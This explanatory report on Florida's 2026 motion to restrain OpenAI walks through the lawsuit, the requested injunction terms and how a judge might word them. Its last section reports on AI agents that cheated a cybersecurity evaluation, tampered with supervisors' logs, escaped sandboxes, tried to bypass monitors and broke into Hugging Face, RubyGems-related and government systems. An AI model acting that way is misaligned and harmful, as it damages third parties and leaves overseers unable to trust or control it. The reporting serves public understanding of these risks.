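# Florida's September 2026 request to stop OpenAI building new models without independent oversight

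## The lawsuit behind the motion

The San Francisco company OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions, writes text and computer code, and in its later versions can operate a computer. On 1 June 2026 the state of Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of selling a dangerous product while telling the public it was safe. On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the judge in that lawsuit to restrain the company before any trial (the motion). The motion's most far-reaching term would bar OpenAI from developing new AI models without safety guardrails approved by someone outside the company (the third-party approval condition). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier filed the motion in the circuit court of Highlands County, in rural central Florida.

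The motion asks for a temporary injunction, a court order that restrains a party while a case is pending. Federal courts call it a preliminary injunction. It is meant to prevent harm that a later judgment could not undo, and it does not settle who is right. A defendant who disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court. The order lasts until the judge lifts it or the case ends, when a permanent injunction may replace it. Because the motion is part of a lawsuit, the judge has to consider the underlying claims, which Florida set out in June.

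### The parties

The plaintiff is the Department of Legal Affairs, the formal name for the attorney general's office. Because the case is civil, the office cannot ask for a prison sentence and has to prove its claims as any other plaintiff would. Unlike other plaintiffs, it does not need to have suffered an injury itself. Florida law lets it enforce the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's main consumer protection law, when it determines that a case serves the public interest. The office also says it has wide discretion to bring common-law claims, which rest on judges' past decisions rather than a statute. Under FDUTPA it can seek injunctions, compensation and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

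The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), the 83-page filing that opened the case, names five OpenAI entities. By the state's account, the OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc., is the nonprofit parent that governs the others and sets safety policy. OpenAI Group PBC is the main for-profit company, which builds and markets the products. OpenAI OpCo handles ChatGPT's operational development and subscriptions. OpenAI Global is OpCo's direct parent, and OpenAI Holdings owns the core intellectual property. All five are Delaware entities with their main offices in San Francisco. To justify suing them in Florida, the state points to millions of ChatGPT users there, including thousands in Highlands County, and to tens of thousands of users under 13.

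Altman is the sixth defendant. A chief executive is not liable for a company's wrongs merely because he holds the job, so the state alleges that Altman was personally involved: he chose which ChatGPT features went into production, approved the conduct at issue and profited from it. Its most specific allegation is that he personally pushed out GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, without sufficient safety review.

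### From the shooting to the complaint

The lawsuit grew out of a mass shooting on 17 April 2025, when a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. On 9 April 2026, Uthmeier announced on X an investigation of OpenAI. *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Fabbro, 2026) reports that he accused the company of activities that had hurt children, endangered Americans and "facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting."

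The Office of Statewide Prosecution then opened a criminal investigation, after prosecutors had read chat logs between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, whom the attorney general's office identifies as the gunman. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, demanded a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, all of OpenAI's public statements about the attack, and organizational charts of its leadership on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. Sources disagree about when the investigation began. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the office's press release about the June lawsuit, puts the start in the previous month, which would be May. *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, from the legal news service Law360, dates it to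 April.

An OpenAI spokesperson rejected the premise, saying in a statement that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity," according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

The criminal investigation was still open when the state brought its separate civil case. Prosecutors would have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In the civil case, the state needs only to show that its version is more likely true than not, and it can ask a judge to change how the company operates. At a press conference in June, Uthmeier said OpenAI and Altman should pay by "opening up their checkbook and changing the program" so that it had parental controls, as quoted by Law360. *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that the state requested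 civil penalties and limits on collecting children's data. The public case did not yet include a request to halt new models.

### What the state alleges

Most of the complaint is a factual narrative, mainly about the gap between what OpenAI advertised and what it sold. The state describes OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and advertisements in which the chatbot helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, with no warning that it can be wrong. The state contrasts these with a study by the BBC and NPR that found errors in about 45% of AI answers about the news, a figure that covers several companies' assistants, including ChatGPT. The more serious allegations are that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide, helped mass shooters and fostered addiction in minors.

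Florida blames these harms on haste and the pursuit of profit. It recounts how OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and removed its cap on investors' profits in October 2025. It also quotes former employees who said that AI firms had financial reasons to avoid oversight. In a 2025 talk, Altman said that OpenAI learned to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low," but the state's lawyers reply that the stakes are not low.

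These allegations vary in how well the state can vouch for them. Its lawyers say they have personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements. They plead everything else "upon information and belief," the usual phrase for claims a party believes but has not yet proved, and many of the footnotes cite press articles. OpenAI's own admissions are stronger evidence. In 2025, for instance, the company conceded that a version of GPT-4o had leaned toward answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous."

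### The ten counts

Florida brings ten counts, which are separate legal claims, and it can lose some and still win on others. Four rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), five on common law, and the last on both statute and common law.

1. Unfair and immoral practices, under FDUTPA. A practice is unfair if it runs against settled public policy and is also unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. The state lists ten such practices, among them offering ChatGPT to children without age checks, building in features that prolong use, and selling a product without adequate safety testing.
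2. Unconscionable practices, under FDUTPA. The test the state quotes requires both a lack of meaningful choice and terms that unreasonably favor the other side. Florida points to take-it-or-leave-it terms of use, over which no child could bargain.
3. Deceptive practices, under FDUTPA. This covers any statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. The state includes OpenAI's claims about safety, capability and testing, and also ChatGPT's habit of speaking in the first person, as if it were human.
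4. Unfair practices based on a federal privacy law, again under FDUTPA. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires parental consent before an online service collects data from children under 13. Florida argues that OpenAI breaks this rule, and that breaking it is also a violation of FDUTPA.
5. Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The state says that OpenAI and Altman owed the public a safe design, proper testing and warnings, and supplied none of them.
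6. Gross negligence, which means conscious disregard of a serious danger. Here the state relies on warnings from OpenAI's own scientists and on the release of GPT-4o.
7. Strict liability for a design defect. Under strict liability a manufacturer answers for a dangerous product even if it was not careless. Florida argues that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its risks outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot.
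8. Strict liability for failure to warn. The same principle applies to a product sold without adequate warnings, in this case about self-harm, violence, addiction and cognitive decline.
9. Fraudulent misrepresentation, a false statement on which people rely to their cost. The state bases this claim largely on OpenAI's slogan that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default," and brings it against the companies alone, leaving Altman out.
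10. Public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably harms the health, safety or comfort of the public, which a court may order stopped. Florida says that the conduct in the other nine counts adds up to one.

The children's data claim in the fourth count depends on whether OpenAI actually knows that it is collecting children's data, which OpenAI can contest. COPPA applies to services directed at children and to operators with that knowledge. The state alleges the knowledge on information and belief, and adds that a child can open an account by entering a false date of birth. It also says that OpenAI starts collecting data when a conversation begins, before the user has opened an account or seen the terms of service.

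After a jury trial, Florida wants the court to declare ChatGPT's marketing and distribution in the state a public nuisance and to find that the defendants breached their duty of care. It asks for damages, including triple and punitive damages, legal costs and the civil penalties. Because ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, the total penalties would depend heavily on what a court counted as one violation. The state also asks for three permanent injunctions. The first would forbid the practices that violate FDUTPA or the nuisance statutes. The second would stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 until it had met five conditions, including written notice and verifiable parental consent. The third would bar the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them.

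None of this mentions the development of new models. Every count concerns ChatGPT as a product that OpenAI offers to people in Florida. The most closely related allegation is that OpenAI designed and sold ChatGPT without adequate safety testing, which the first permanent injunction could cover. The complaint also supports a request for some kind of interim order, because each FDUTPA count alleges that the public will suffer irreparable injury unless the court restrains the defendants "temporarily and permanently." The interim order that the state requested in September went considerably further than the final order it had described in the complaint.

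### To federal court and back

Before the state could pursue an injunction, the parties spent part of the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. A defendant sued in state court may move the case to federal court, a step called removal, if the federal court could have heard it originally, for instance because the claims arise under federal law. OpenAI removed the case on that basis, arguing that Florida's references to COPPA raised federal questions. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in the Fort Pierce federal court, according to the local public radio station WQCS (*OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*).

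Florida's lawyers had anticipated the argument. They wrote in the complaint that they brought the action "exclusively under the laws of the State of Florida" and disclaimed any federal claim that a reader might find in it. In the count about children's data, they likewise said that the state was not enforcing COPPA, only treating a breach of it as an unfair practice under Florida law.

On 10 July the state asked Cannon to send the case back to state court (remand). It argued that COPPA was one of several theories behind its consumer protection claims, and that many of the others, such as those about safety warnings and product testing, had nothing to do with children's privacy. WQCS also reported that Florida wanted OpenAI to pay its legal costs, on the ground that the company had no objectively reasonable basis for removal. The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous"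 and accused the company of trying to delay the case, as the legal newswire Mealey's reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

Florida succeeded in having the case returned to state court. Mealey's reported the federal judge's decision on 10 September in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), and Dickerson (2026) confirmed it four days later in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Mealey's doesn't name the judge or date the ruling, which came no later than 10 September. Cannon probably wrote the order, since she had the case in July.

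The judge gave two reasons. First, a state consumer protection claim does not become a federal case just because the plaintiff uses a breach of federal law to prove it. Second, complete preemption did not apply. Preemption is the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, and it is normally a defense that either a state or a federal judge can consider. Complete preemption is a rare, stronger version in which Congress has taken over a subject so fully that courts treat any state claim about it as a federal claim. The ruling settled which court should hear the case, but OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that federal law displaces some of Florida's claims.

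### Where the motion stands

Uthmeier filed the motion on 28 September, less than three weeks after the first report of the remand. It asks for orders against both OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, and would also keep minors off ChatGPT. The motion is part of the civil case of 1 June, according to Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. The criminal side of the state's inquiry remains separate.

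Some early coverage made the filing sound more urgent than it was. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, both used "emergency" in their headlines. Axios also used the word, but later corrected the article by Walker and Lotz (2026), *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, to say that Florida requested a temporary injunction, "not an emergency injunction." A party that seeks an emergency order wants the judge to act within days or even hours, sometimes before the other side has replied. With an ordinary motion for a temporary injunction, the defendant normally gets notice, a chance to respond in writing and a hearing.

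In OpenAI's only reported response, spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters Walker and Lotz that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." He did not address the legal claims.

News coverage of the motion dates from 28 to 30 September. By early December 2026, no outlet had reported a written opposition from OpenAI, a hearing or a ruling. An order stopping OpenAI from developing models would have made headlines, so the judge has very probably not granted that part of the request. But OpenAI could have filed an opposition, or the judge could have set a hearing date, without any press coverage. Only the court's docket would show whether either has happened.

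## What Florida asked the court to order

Florida makes six demands in the motion. Five concern the existing ChatGPT: who may use it, what data it collects from children, how OpenAI advertises it, how human it sounds, and how it keeps people talking. The sixth, the third-party approval condition, concerns models that OpenAI has not yet built. *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest list, and *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development* (Rohrer, 2026) quotes some of the state's wording. The judge could grant only some of the demands.

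### New models

The state's lawyers want OpenAI to stop developing what they call a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" unless it has "third-party approved safety guardrails." Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) excerpts both phrases from an Ars Technica report. "Guardrails" is a loose word for anything that keeps an AI system from doing harm. It can mean a filter that blocks certain answers, or barriers that confine an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by acting on computers) to the machines it has permission to use.

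To comply, OpenAI would have to find an approver, submit its safeguards and wait for an answer. Walker and Lotz reported that the company had recently chosen to pause training on its most capable models, and would resume only with more safeguards and "alignment improvements," meaning better ways to make models do what people intend. OpenAI can end that pause whenever it is satisfied, but Florida's condition would also require an outsider's approval, and a judge could punish the company for proceeding without it.

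Calling the technology a "product" helps the state. The complaint's strict liability counts only work if ChatGPT is a product, and a model still in training is not on sale. The state's lawyers tie future models to the chatbot they sued over by describing OpenAI's research as continued work on one risky product. The phrase is less useful as a standard because it describes the present risk as unacceptable without indicating what risk would be acceptable.

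### Minors

Florida wants the court to bar minors in the state from using ChatGPT. This goes well beyond what it asked for in June, when Uthmeier was still talking about parental controls, which assume that children will use the chatbot. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, lists the complaint's requests, which do not include a ban on minors using ChatGPT.

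OpenAI currently lets teenagers use ChatGPT and tries to make it safer for them. In a statement carried by WNYC in June, spokesperson Kayla Wood said that the company uses an age prediction tool and gives a more protective version of ChatGPT to minors and to anyone whose age it is unsure about. Parents also get tools to monitor their children's use. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* notes that the free version of ChatGPT has no real age verification.

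A ban would require OpenAI to block these users, so it would need much better information about who they are. When the age-prediction tool makes a mistake now, an adult gets an overcautious chatbot or a teenager gets the adult version. Under a ban, the same mistakes would lock adults out or put the company in breach of a court order. The surest way to prevent them is to ask every user in Florida, including adults, for identification. OpenAI would also have to determine which users are in Florida, though people can hide their location with widely available software. It would have to check ages before the first message or stop offering ChatGPT to people without accounts.

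How strict the ban would be depends on whether it covers minors "using" ChatGPT, as Stan describes it, or OpenAI "offering" it to them, as Law360 does. If the order forbids any use, OpenAI would breach it as soon as a 16-year-old used a parent's account. OpenAI could comply with an order against offering the service, particularly one that specified which age checks were sufficient.

### Children's data

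The state also wants OpenAI to stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards. This demand carries over from the complaint. According to EPIC, the safeguards in the complaint also included a choice to opt out and limits on how much data the company collects. Uthmeier put the demand more broadly when he spoke, saying "no more harvesting children's data" without mentioning an age limit or an exception for parental consent.

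OpenAI would need to know a user's age before collecting any data. Because Florida says that collection starts with the conversation, asking for age at sign-up would be too late for people who chat without an account. For each child under 13, the company would then have to get a parent's consent, discard the data or refuse the service. This term would be the main protection for young children if the judge refused to ban minors. If the judge granted the ban, the term would matter mainly for children who got past it, and for children in other states if the order applied there. The news reports describe the term as a limit on collection and do not mention deleting old data or retiring models trained on it.

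This is probably the easiest of the six demands to turn into a workable order. The federal children's privacy law (COPPA) and its regulations already define a child, personal information and valid parental consent, and companies have followed them for years.

### Claims of safety and accuracy

Rohrer quotes the state's request to prevent OpenAI from "falsely advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate, or reliable." In his video, Uthmeier left out "falsely" and said "no more calling this product safe, accurate or reliable."

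If the order left out the word "falsely," OpenAI would have to remove every such claim from its advertisements, app store listings and help pages, starting with the slogan about keeping teens safe by default that the state attacks in its fraud count. Including the word would let the company keep any claim it can prove, such as a measured error rate on a named test. But the parties disagree about which claims are false, and a trial is supposed to settle that. Until then, OpenAI would have to guess how the judge will rule and risk punishment if it guessed wrong. The state could avoid this by listing the sentences it objects to, though restricting what a company may say would still raise free speech problems.

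It is also unclear what counts as advertising. The term might cover OpenAI's technical reports on how its models perform in safety tests, since a customer may read a good result as a promise. It might also cover ChatGPT's answers to users who ask whether it is reliable.

### Human-like manner and long conversations

Florida objects to how ChatGPT talks as well as to what OpenAI says about it. Stan reports that the state is targeting the chatbot's human-like manner, including first-person language, and wants to stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. In Rohrer's account, ChatGPT would have to stop "soliciting engagement," and OpenAI would have to stop giving it "human" attributes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*, a summary based on Axios's reporting, combines the two into a narrower ban on soliciting engagement in ways that mimic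 human conversation, which would still allow a chatbot to say "I" if it didn't solicit engagement.

OpenAI could remove much of the first-person language by changing the standing instructions it gives the model before each conversation. But models do not always follow such instructions, because they learn their manner of speaking in training. To remove the habit thoroughly, OpenAI would probably have to train the model further, and the third-party approval condition might forbid that until an outsider had approved the guardrails. OpenAI could therefore need outside approval to comply with the order's term on first-person language.

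Someone would also have to decide which human attributes count. If a user asks for a cover letter, the "I" in it refers to the user. A spoken version of ChatGPT sounds human whatever pronouns it uses. An order could cover only specific listed features, such as claims to have feelings or a personal history.

The demand about long conversations has a similar difficulty. Chatbots often end an answer with a question or an offer of more help. Some of these questions only keep the user typing, while others are needed to clarify the request. Stan's wording would allow the necessary ones, since it refers to the purpose of keeping users engaged, but that purpose is hard to prove from a transcript. A flat ban on follow-up questions would be simple to enforce but could be dangerous. When someone mentions suicide, one of the harms Florida sued over, the best reply may be to ask whether they are safe.

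### What the third-party approval condition leaves open

The published accounts of the motion quote four words of the condition, "third-party approved safety guardrails," and paraphrase the rest in slightly different ways. These differences show how much the condition's meaning would depend on how its terms are defined. None of the accounts mentions a definition, but the motion's full text, or a draft order submitted with it, may contain one.

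The reports also differ on what the outsider would approve. In the quoted words, the outsider approves the guardrails, so OpenAI could design its own and submit them. Stan refers to "independent safety guardrails," which could mean that outsiders build or operate them. Free Press Journal has "third-party safety guardrails and approval," which could mean that the outsider must also approve the model.

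No report identifies the third party, which could be a federal agency, a university laboratory, a commercial auditor or an expert the judge picks. It is also unreported who would make the appointment. If OpenAI chose and paid the third party, it could look for a lenient one. If the attorney general chose, one side in the lawsuit would hold a veto over the other side's main business. OpenAI has supported some kinds of outside audit, but that doesn't mean it would agree to stop work until an auditor is satisfied.

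There is no reported deadline for a decision or way to appeal a refusal. An approver who never answered would stop development as effectively as one who refused. A shortage of qualified people willing to take the job would also stop it, and that is a real possibility because an approver could be sued over a wrong approval.

The standard for approval is also missing, and the word "guardrails" doesn't provide one, because its meaning depends on the risk. According to Walker and Lotz, the state's lawyers quote researchers who tested how ChatGPT treats minors and concluded that "there are no guardrails," meaning limits on what a chatbot will tell a child. The motion also describes agents that got around their restraints and broke into other organizations' systems. Guardrails against that are a matter of computer security, which an expert on teenagers' mental health would not be qualified to judge.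 Rohrer comes closest to a standard, writing that Uthmeier wants development to stop until the products are "safe enough for the general public." That wording is Rohrer's, and it would be circular as a legal test, since OpenAI would have to do development work to make an unsafe product safe.

The words "new" and "developing" are harder to interpret. In his video, Uthmeier called for "No new model development without independent safety guardrails." He may have meant that OpenAI should develop no new models, or that it should do no new development on any model. Rohrer's description of the filing omits "new" and says OpenAI would be barred from developing "its AI models."

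The requested halt might last a few weeks or the whole lawsuit. Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, describes it as a stop until additional safety measures are in place. This suggests that OpenAI would have to meet the condition only once before resuming all development. But the condition could just as well apply separately to each new model until the case ends or the judge lifts the order. Because OpenAI trains models one after another, that would amount to a licensing system for the length of the lawsuit, and lawsuits of this size often take years.

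Stan describes the ban on minors as limited to Florida but mentions no such limit for new models. Sutton described the request as restricting how OpenAI operates ChatGPT "in Florida." If that limit applied to model development, the condition would have almost no effect, because OpenAI has its main offices in San Francisco and none of the reports places any of its training in Florida. A court with authority over a company can order it to act, or to stop acting, outside the court's own state, but whether this court may go so far here depends on constitutional limits as well as the wording of the order.

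### Applying the condition to four cases

If the judge adopted the reported wording and barred OpenAI from developing new AI models without third-party approved safety guardrails, the order would clearly cover some of the company's activities. Whether it covered others would depend on how it was interpreted.

OpenAI would violate the order, under every published version of its wording, if it began training a larger successor to its current models from scratch before any outsider had approved safeguards. It is less clear whether the order would cover the work that precedes a large training run, such as collecting data, comparing designs and training small trial models, because the order would not define when development begins. It would also set no minimum model size. OpenAI's age prediction tool almost certainly relies on an AI model, so building a better one to keep minors off ChatGPT could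 need the same approval as building the company's next flagship model.

Whether the requested order would cover further training of an existing model depends on what "new" means. Companies keep training models after release to correct faults, add skills or change their tone. This changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, though the model may keep its old name. If "new" means trained from scratch, OpenAI could go on improving its existing models without limit and call each result an update. That would be a large loophole, because later training can add a great deal of ability. If "new" means any changed set of weights, the company would need outside approval even for routine repairs, such as correcting the kind of flattery it admitted in GPT-4o.

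The requested order would mostly not cover OpenAI's internal use of its models. Running a finished model is not developing one, so staff could keep using an unreleased model for accounting or email. Work on that model's successor would count as development, even if the model wrote the code. But an unreleased agent could still break into someone else's computers, and an order that covered only development would leave OpenAI free to run an agent it had already built, with whatever guardrails it chose.

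It is less clear whether the order would cover public release. If OpenAI had finished a model before the order, it could argue that selling a model is different from developing it, and the plain wording would favor OpenAI. The state could reply that companies keep adjusting their models until launch and afterward, so a release always involves some development. A model that OpenAI built after the order, with approved guardrails, would apparently not need a second approval before going on sale. This would be strange in a consumer protection case, since consumers are exposed to a model only when the company releases it. ChatGPT's existing models could stay on the market however the order is read, subject to the motion's other terms.

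### The rule against vague injunctions

The case is back in state court, so Florida's procedural rules apply. Rule 1.610(c) of the Florida Rules of Civil Procedure requires every injunction to state its reasons and to describe the acts it forbids in reasonable detail, without referring to a pleading or another document. In *Pizio v. Babcock* (1954), the Florida Supreme Court explained that an injunction should leave no one in doubt about what they have to do.

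Federal courts have a nearly identical rule, which the US Supreme Court enforced in *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974). Three judges in Wisconsin had found the state's procedure for committing people to mental hospitals unconstitutional. Their order merely referred to their earlier opinion, which condemned "the present Wisconsin scheme" without listing what officials had to stop doing. The Supreme Court set the order aside.

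These requirements apply to the judge's order, so a vague motion can still lead to a valid injunction. But the judge could not just write "granted" on Florida's motion and leave OpenAI to look up the terms. The ban on outside documents also creates a problem for the third-party approval condition. If the approver later listed the required safeguards, much of what OpenAI had to do would be in that list and not in the order. The state could reasonably answer that the forbidden act, developing a model without approval, would appear in the order itself. Courts can order a landowner not to build without a permit, though a landowner knows which office issues permits and can read the building code before applying.

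For comparison, a California judge issued a very specific order against OpenAI in April. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn required the company to keep one man's account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction. The man's former girlfriend had sued, alleging that he used ChatGPT to harass her. OpenAI knew what it had to do and for how long, and anyone with access to the system could check whether it had complied.

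Under Rule 1.610(c), an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. An injunction against OpenAI would cover an engineer there who knowingly started a forbidden training run, and perhaps a cloud company that knowingly hosted it. Altman would be bound both as an officer and as a defendant. An order restraining him personally from developing models would still apply if he left OpenAI and built them elsewhere.

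### Enforcement by contempt

A court enforces an injunction through contempt, its power to compel or punish anyone who disobeys its orders. If the state believed OpenAI had broken the injunction, it would file a motion describing the violation, and the judge would hold a hearing where the company could defend itself.

Civil contempt is meant to produce compliance. The judge might fine OpenAI a set amount for each day that an unapproved training run continued. The judge can also make the violator pay for losses the violation caused. In serious cases, a court can jail a person who is able to comply until they do. A court can't jail a company, which is one reason it matters that the state named Altman. A fine on OpenAI would have to be large to work, since a company that spends heavily on each model might treat a small daily fine as another training cost.

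Criminal contempt punishes a past violation with a fixed fine or jail term that later obedience does not cancel. The accused has most of the protections of a criminal trial, including proof beyond a reasonable doubt and, if the sentence could exceed six months, a jury.

Both forms depend on clear wording. A judge cannot properly punish someone for breaking a command the order never clearly gave. If OpenAI retrained an existing model under an order that mentioned only "new" models, its lawyers would argue that the company had read the word in its ordinary sense, and they would have a good chance of winning. A vague order is also bad for OpenAI, because a cautious company will stop any work the order might cover, including work the judge never meant to forbid. Altman would have more reason than most to be cautious because he would face personal penalties.

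The state would also have to detect violations. Anyone in Florida can check whether ChatGPT says "I," but a training run takes place inside a data center, and outsiders may learn of it only when the company announces the result. Without inspections or sworn reports, the state would rely on whistleblowers to police the most ambitious part of its order.

### How a judge could repair the wording

If the judge found that Florida was entitled to some limit on new models, the simplest way to make it precise would be to define the covered models by computing power. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later training as well as the original run. A similar definition in Florida would exempt trial models and age prediction tools, and would stop OpenAI from avoiding the order by calling a heavily retrained model an update.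 But it would miss smaller models that turned out to be dangerous, so the judge might add a test for abilities such as breaking into computer systems without help.

The order could then name the approver. Each side might propose candidates without financial ties to OpenAI or the attorney general's office, and the judge would choose one and direct OpenAI to pay the approver. The order would list the safeguards the approver must check, such as that agents under test cannot reach the open internet and that staff can shut them down. It would also set a deadline for the approver's decision and allow urgent security repairs in the meantime.

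With those details added, the central sentence might read, "Until further order, OpenAI shall not begin or continue training any model above the stated threshold, at any location, unless the named expert has certified in writing that the safeguards listed in this order are in place." OpenAI would then know what the order required, even if it thought the order was unlawful.

A monitor would inspect OpenAI's computing records, interview staff and report to the judge on whether the company was obeying the order, whereas the approver would decide whether its safeguards were good enough. One person could do both jobs, though someone who had approved a safeguard might be slow to report that it had failed. FDUTPA would let the judge appoint a special magistrate, a person who carries out defined tasks for the court. A monitor with access to the computing records could also detect a secret training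 run, which the state would struggle to do from outside.

However, the judge would have to keep the final decision. Florida's appeal courts have repeatedly overturned family court orders that let a therapist or guardian decide when a parent could see a child, because the judge must decide that. Giving an expert unreviewable power to stop a company's research would be open to the same objection. The usual solution is for the expert to make a recommendation, which either side can take to the judge, who may hold a hearing before ruling. A trial judge in Highlands County would then decide whether the safeguards on one of the world's most advanced AI models were good enough, probably after hearing conflicting testimony from paid experts.

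## The evidence of danger the motion relies on

Florida supports these demands with two largely unrelated sets of evidence. One concerns OpenAI's AI agents, which broke into other organizations' computers or tried to. The other concerns people who used ChatGPT, especially children, and mostly repeats the complaint. The agents' worst known breach came in July 2026, a month after Florida sued, which probably helps explain why the state asked for much more in September than in June.

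### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is an American company whose platform lets developers share AI models. The agents that attacked it in July ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating with a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, and meant each one to work alone. Instead, they communicated on an unauthorized message board, cooperated to cheat on the test and spent several days hacking Hugging Face.

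The most reliable account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Two METR staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, wrote that the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with the logs that supervisors depend on to find out what an agent has done.

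The investigators had six days on site, a short time for an incident of this size, and OpenAI could redact their report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the report. The investigators also looked beyond OpenAI's definition of the incident, which covered 7–13 July. The version that Redwood Research (2026) published covers events from 26 June.

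The established harm is the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Altman called it the most severe incident OpenAI had seen, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that the motion also cites. Some people at OpenAI told Mills they saw it as a one-off, because the test was unusual and the company had since improved its controls. But in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

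In these accounts, the agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better score, and nothing suggests that they were trying to harm the company. That helps OpenAI if the issue is whether its models are malicious, but it doesn't help much on safety, because an ordinary goal was enough to make hundreds of agents break into a company that had nothing to do with the test.

### RubyGems, US government sites and Australian Medicare

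Stan lists three other incidents in the motion. In one, agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes ready-made code for the programming language Ruby. Such services are attractive targets because developers build the code into their own programs, so one corrupted package can spread widely. Stan does not say that any corrupted code reached users.

Agents also tried to hack US government websites. For this, Mills cites OpenAI, unnamed sources, and reports by Reuters and *The New York Times* from 25 September, three days before Florida filed the motion. In Australia, an agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Axios had reported the breach by 24 September.

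Sutton summarized the motion as citing agents that had "infiltrated government websites," but Mills and Walker and Lotz describe only attempts against the American sites. In their accounts, an agent entered only one government site, the Australian portal. The damage there is uncertain. A statistics portal would normally hold totals, such as the number of claims for a treatment, and the coverage of the motion does not mention stolen patient records.

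The state has much less evidence about these three incidents than about the Hugging Face incident. METR's investigation did not cover them, and press accounts of the motion give neither the dates of the agents' actions nor an estimate of the harm. In late September OpenAI was still reviewing what its agents had done, and Altman conceded that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked." The company's spokesperson answered in general terms, saying that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves." OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models.

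Sutton adds that some of the incidents in the motion happened "without OpenAI's knowledge." This may be the most useful part of the agent evidence for Florida, which claims that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology. OpenAI can cite its monitoring in response to an intrusion that it caught and stopped, but it is poorly placed to vouch for its safeguards when it did not know that an agent had left the sandbox.

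### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills published her article on Saturday 26 September, and the state's lawyers had cited it in the motion by Monday. She reported that OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months in which a model had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The motion quotes her list, which includes escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to bypass monitors. According to Walker and Lotz, the public had previously heard of only dozens of incidents.

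The total is a poor measure of how much danger the public faced. For most of the incidents examined so far, the investigators know of no real-world harm. The total includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some results of red-teaming, in which a company provokes a model to see whether it will misbehave. Mills gives no separate figure for OpenAI, the only one of the two companies that Florida is suing.

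The number of test runs also matters. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, which it had designed so that the model could finish the task only by escaping. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempted escapes, even if none affected anyone outside the laboratory.

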